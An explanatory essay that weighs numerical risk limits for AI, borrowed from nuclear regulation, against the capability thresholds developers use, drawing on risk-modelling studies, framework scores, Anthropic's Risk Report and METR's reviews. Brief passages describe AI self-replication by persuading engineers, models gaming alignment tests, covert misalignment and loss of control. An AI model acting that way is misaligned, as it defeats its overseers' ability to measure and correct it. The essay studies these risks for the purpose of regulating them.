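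Harm has no such definition. Even self-replication, one of the clearer red lines, is hard to define. A system might train another model to imitate its answers, or persuade an engineer to move its files. A narrow definition of copying would permit both, while a broad one might prohibit routine backups. Dangerous knowledge is even harder to define, because the same correct answer to a chemistry question can help a student or a poisoner, and the two uses can't be told apart from the text of the answer.

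A proof is also only as reliable as its world model. Let *b* be the bound on the probability of harm that a developer has proved within the model, and let *q* be the probability that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

probability of harm ≤ *b* + *q*.

If *b* is one in a billion and *q* is one in 1,000, the developer has guaranteed only that the risk is below about one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit. Better automated provers could reduce *b* or make it easier to obtain, but they would not change *q*. To meet the limit, the developer would need separate reason to believe that the chance of a serious error in the world model is below one in 100 million.

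One response is to make the world model pessimistic by assuming that people will run any code the system writes and follow any advice it gives. Most errors in the model would then overstate the danger. But very few useful systems would pass, because an assistant could do great harm if people did everything it said.

Another response is to prove something about the software around the network. A program that blocks all internet connections has understandable parts and a precise job, and a proof that it works might hold whatever the network does. The proof would not cover what people did with the network's answers. Russell's well-founded AI would replace the network itself, but its developers would still need a definition of harm and an accurate model of the world.

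### Is a reactor the right comparison?

A reactor stays in one place, does one job and obeys physical laws that engineers can test. The NRC could therefore apply its individual-risk goal to people within a mile of a plant and its wider risk goal to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI might have to cover the whole world. An AI developer also can't list its model's uses in advance, because other companies adapt the model for their own purposes.

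Some critics compare AI to electricity, since nobody holds electricity suppliers responsible for everything their customers do. Koessler and colleagues accept the point but note that courts already deal with it, because causing a harm does not always make someone liable. A regulator could likewise limit the threshold to harms that follow directly from building or using a system. The threshold would then cover deaths in an AI-assisted attack but not the effects of job losses.

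A more serious difference between nuclear power and AI is the role of adversaries. Nuclear regulators leave deliberate attacks out of their accident probabilities, but deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of AI, and in loss-of-control scenarios the AI system itself becomes the adversary. A regulator who followed nuclear practice closely would leave both dangers out of the calculated probability and judge them qualitatively, much as AI companies do now.

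Nuclear engineers, however, began with incomplete knowledge. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, point out that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked earthquakes and ageing components. Regulators nevertheless kept the method and improved it. Guerra and Khlaaf also note that Chauncey Starr, who formalised risk analysis for nuclear power in 1969, considered acceptable risk inseparable from public attitudes. Better science alone would therefore not settle how much risk to allow.

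Developers could also copy nuclear safeguards without copying the numerical risk thresholds. In *The Atlantic*, the former OpenAI employee David Robinson called for AI to adopt the layered protections of aviation and nuclear power, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning".

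Some specialists in safety assurance think AI developers have borrowed too little from these industries. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly try to justify a finished system at release, whereas those in established industries cover a system's whole life. They write that aircraft are safe because of choices made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already taken. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this criticism because they apply while a model is still in training. Ziosi and colleagues are less sure that safety cases suit AI at all. Engineers designed them for mature technologies, and a well-argued case can create false confidence if its writers have missed hazards.

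Guerra and Khlaaf's main concern is that AI companies are helping to weaken nuclear regulation itself. The companies want new reactors quickly to power their data centres. Guerra and Khlaaf say this has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider long-standing protections, including the principle that radiation exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable.

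## Where the two sides part and what the evidence shows

### Can anyone estimate AI risk well enough to regulate by it?

Russell can defend his limit even if nobody can estimate the extinction risk of today's models. He must believe that developers could eventually build useful systems whose risk they can estimate, and that society should do without riskier or less predictable ones until then. Companies that rely on capability thresholds must believe that they can recognise dangerous abilities and choose adequate safeguards without estimating the probability of harm.

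Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, developed the step-by-step method for cyberattacks, one of the most detailed attempts to estimate AI risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) counted about 560 combinations of attacker, target and technique and narrowed them to nine scenarios. They base the starting estimates, which assume attackers without AI, on incident reports, statistics and expert review. Experts then say how each estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty from a benchmark, a standard set of tests. The researchers combine the answers using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a value for each quantity from an expert's range and calculates the resulting damage.

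The calculation in each round is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

In an invented example, 20 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised the number of gangs to 25, the attempts per gang to 60, the success rate to 6% and the damage per success to $220,000, the total would almost double to $19.8 million, although no single quantity would rise by more than a quarter.

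Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked human experts to estimate quantities in one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized companies. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. A full set was 50 estimates per specialist, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The nine then discussed their answers and revised them.

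This process takes weeks or months, so the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five imaginary specialists. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the human estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

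The human results were also lopsided, with a minority of very costly outcomes pulling the average above the range that contained the middle half of the simulated outcomes. One specialist gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for attackers without AI, apparently having overlooked that estimate. In two of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 seemed to reduce the risk, partly because the imaginary specialists gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now.

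A small test of the starting estimates went better. The researchers sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and the expert objected to all three. Only one expert was tested, but the result suggests that specialists can recognise a bad estimate in their own field.

A regulator could reject a system far above Russell's limit even if the risk estimate were uncertain by a factor of ten. If an estimate of 1 in 1,000 per year were ten times too high, the true risk would be 1 in 10,000, which is still 10,000 times the limit. Approving a system just below the limit would require a much better estimate.

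For extinction, analysts lack even rough figures of this quality. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control too, although there is no baseline for it. For simplicity, they also assign zero probability to routes to harm that they haven't modelled, which is the incompleteness that troubled nuclear regulators. Extinction is the most extreme outcome, and they say the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, extreme outcomes cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those risks separately.

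Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Companies publish scores on tests of alignment (how well a model's aims match what its developers intended), but Cotra says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game these tests.

Comparing predicted with recorded losses over several years would show whether the method works for cybercrime. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, something in their model is wrong, and they can look for it. But a good record on ransomware would be only weak evidence for an extinction estimate, because the experts would be judging events that none of them had ever seen.

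Companies could still use rough estimates to set their capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024. A company would first decide how much it may add to a risk, for example 0.01 percentage points to the chance that an attacker acquires a biological weapon. Analysts would estimate how capable a model could become before it exceeded that limit, and the company would then test for that level of capability. Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

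At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimated risk or by other factors. In the frameworks they later published, companies adopted capability thresholds but left out the step meant to justify them.

### What developers have demonstrated so far

To check that a company keeps risk acceptably low, an outsider needs to know how much risk the company accepts and why it believes the actual risk is lower. Russell complains that developers have shown neither. Developers would answer that their frameworks and risk reports give enough assurance for the models they have now.

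Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework omits the topic, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. One criterion is whether the company describes in words the most risk it will accept, and another is whether it expresses that level as a probability combined with a severity.

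No company scored above 10% on the second criterion. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no acceptable probability for it. xAI named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage for misuse, and set no tolerance for loss of control. Meta scored highest on the verbal criterion, at 75%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent in each risk area. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for its misalignment thresholds, saying they were still exploratory.

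Companies also set no numerical standards for their safeguards. None committed to anything like a maximum success rate for users who try to get around a model's restrictions, although this rate is far easier to measure than a risk of extinction.

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found for each criterion would score 54%, but it would still lack a numerical risk tolerance because none of the companies scored had one.

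These scores have limitations. Several of the evaluators also developed the quantitative method for cyberattacks, and their criteria give higher scores to companies that use this kind of method. The evaluators assessed published commitments rather than companies' actual practices, and they used a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. Still, the finding about numerical tolerance depends little on their judgement, since a reader can check whether a document contains a probability.

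Anthropic has gone beyond its framework by publishing assessments of the risk from its own models. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". If such misalignment exists, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

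Suppose a catastrophe required all three judgements to be wrong, and their errors were independent. For the combined probability to be 1 in 100 million, each judgement could be wrong only about once in 460 cases. "Somewhat likely" can hardly mean that level of reliability. If it means 80%, the chance that the other two judgements are both wrong would have to be 1 in 20 million. Anthropic did not write the report to meet Russell's limit, and a catastrophe need not be an extinction, but verbal claims of this strength fall far short of his standard.

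Verbal ratings also hide the size of a change. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Readers can't tell from these words whether the estimate doubled or rose a hundredfold. The commentary also reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. In a probabilistic risk assessment, an engineer would use such a failure to revise the safeguard's estimated reliability.

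METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the effectiveness of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

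Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, that argument for safety gets weaker with each more capable successor. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards or training work, the part of the case METR found weakest.

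METR had much greater access to non-public data for a second review, on the risk that AI systems take over AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This weakens the main argument for capability thresholds, because even the abilities proved hard to measure. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that this risk was "very low".

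The law does not yet require more. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take severity and probability into account. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing the code of practice, under which they submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code also calls on them to model systemic risks, though not necessarily in numbers. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues report. It remains unclear what counts as a violation, and violations are harder to detect when the framework is vague.

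In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) outline a process that would test developers' claims more rigorously. Developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with a set tolerance before certifying an AI system. This is close to Russell's rule. They also report that all five industries they studied, including aviation and finance, combine probabilities with firm guarantees against certain events. Because developers can't yet give such guarantees for opaque neural networks, they call for research into provably safe AI, as Russell does.

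### Is one in 100 million the right level?

Even if developers could show that they met any risk limit a government set, the government would still have to choose the limit. Russell's asteroid comparison implies that AI should add no more than roughly the natural background risk, however useful it is. People who weigh benefits against risks must believe that large enough gains can justify a higher risk, and that it makes sense to add up gains and losses that fall on different people.

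A simple way to weigh them is to count expected deaths. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. By the same arithmetic, a risk of 1 in 100 million per year in a population of 8.2 billion amounts to 82 expected deaths a year. If AI prevents *B* deaths a year, the extinction risk at which expected losses equal gains is

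*p* = *B* / 8.2 billion.

About 60 million people die each year from all causes, which gives a sense of how large *B* could be:

| Deaths AI prevents per year | Break-even extinction risk per year | Multiple of Russell's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1 in 100 million | 1 |
| 8,200 | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 600,000 (1% of all deaths) | 1 in 14,000 | 7,300 |
| 60 million (all deaths) | 1 in 137 | 730,000 |

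On this count Russell's limit is far too strict. An AI system that prevented 1% of deaths would be worth having at several thousand times the risk he allows. But if the company heads' guesses are right, the risk is hard to justify even on this count. A 10% risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 1.05% a year, which is more than the 0.73% worth accepting to prevent every death in the world. If the 10% is spread over a century, AI would have to prevent about 8.6 million deaths a year to offset the risk.

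The calculation's key assumption is that only people alive today count. It also treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal losses, and it leaves out benefits such as higher incomes. Including future generations changes the result most. For the third row of the table to yield Russell's limit, extinction would have to count as the loss of 60 trillion lives, or about 460,000 years of births at today's rate. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so surviving that long is not absurd. Philosophers have long disputed whether preventing future people from existing is as bad as killing living ones, and measuring AI systems will not resolve that dispute.

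Russell's rule might also delay the benefits of AI rather than prevent them. If AI would prevent 600,000 deaths a year, a year's delay would lose as many expected lives as an extinction risk of 0.007%. Suppose that releasing a system today carries a one-off extinction risk of 10%. Waiting a year would save lives on balance if safety research in that year brought the risk below 9.993%. Even if the system would prevent every death, the research would only have to bring the risk below about 9.27%.

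The case for waiting weakens as the risk falls. Once the one-off risk is 1 in 100,000, another year's delay would lead to more deaths in the first example than it could prevent, even if research removed the risk entirely. Someone who counts only present people would therefore support Russell in delaying a very dangerous system, but would want to release it long before it met his limit. To decide when to release it, they would need to know how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which is as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

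Adding up lives in this way treats humanity as one patient deciding whether to take a risky medicine. But someone with an incurable illness might gain a great deal from faster AI development, while a healthy child might gain less and would have more years to lose. Russell replies that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. A surgeon may not perform a dangerous operation without consent just because the average patient benefits. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of those affected as one possible basis for accepting a risk, and note that numerical thresholds draw more on maximising overall welfare.

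But consent alone can't settle the figure. If each of eight billion people had a veto, nobody could do anything that carried a small risk to everyone. People who die of a disease that AI might have cured have not consented to the delay. No one has agreed to the risk from asteroids either, and governments pay astronomers to look for them. The comparison therefore shows that Russell's limit is small next to the dangers people already live with, but it doesn't show that people have accepted a risk of that size.

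Public consultation is a practical substitute for individual consent. According to Koessler and colleagues, the NRC used it when setting its nuclear safety goals in 1983. None of the twelve AI companies that Stelling and colleagues evaluated had documented a process for deciding how much risk to accept, and almost none had committed to seeking outside advice on that decision.
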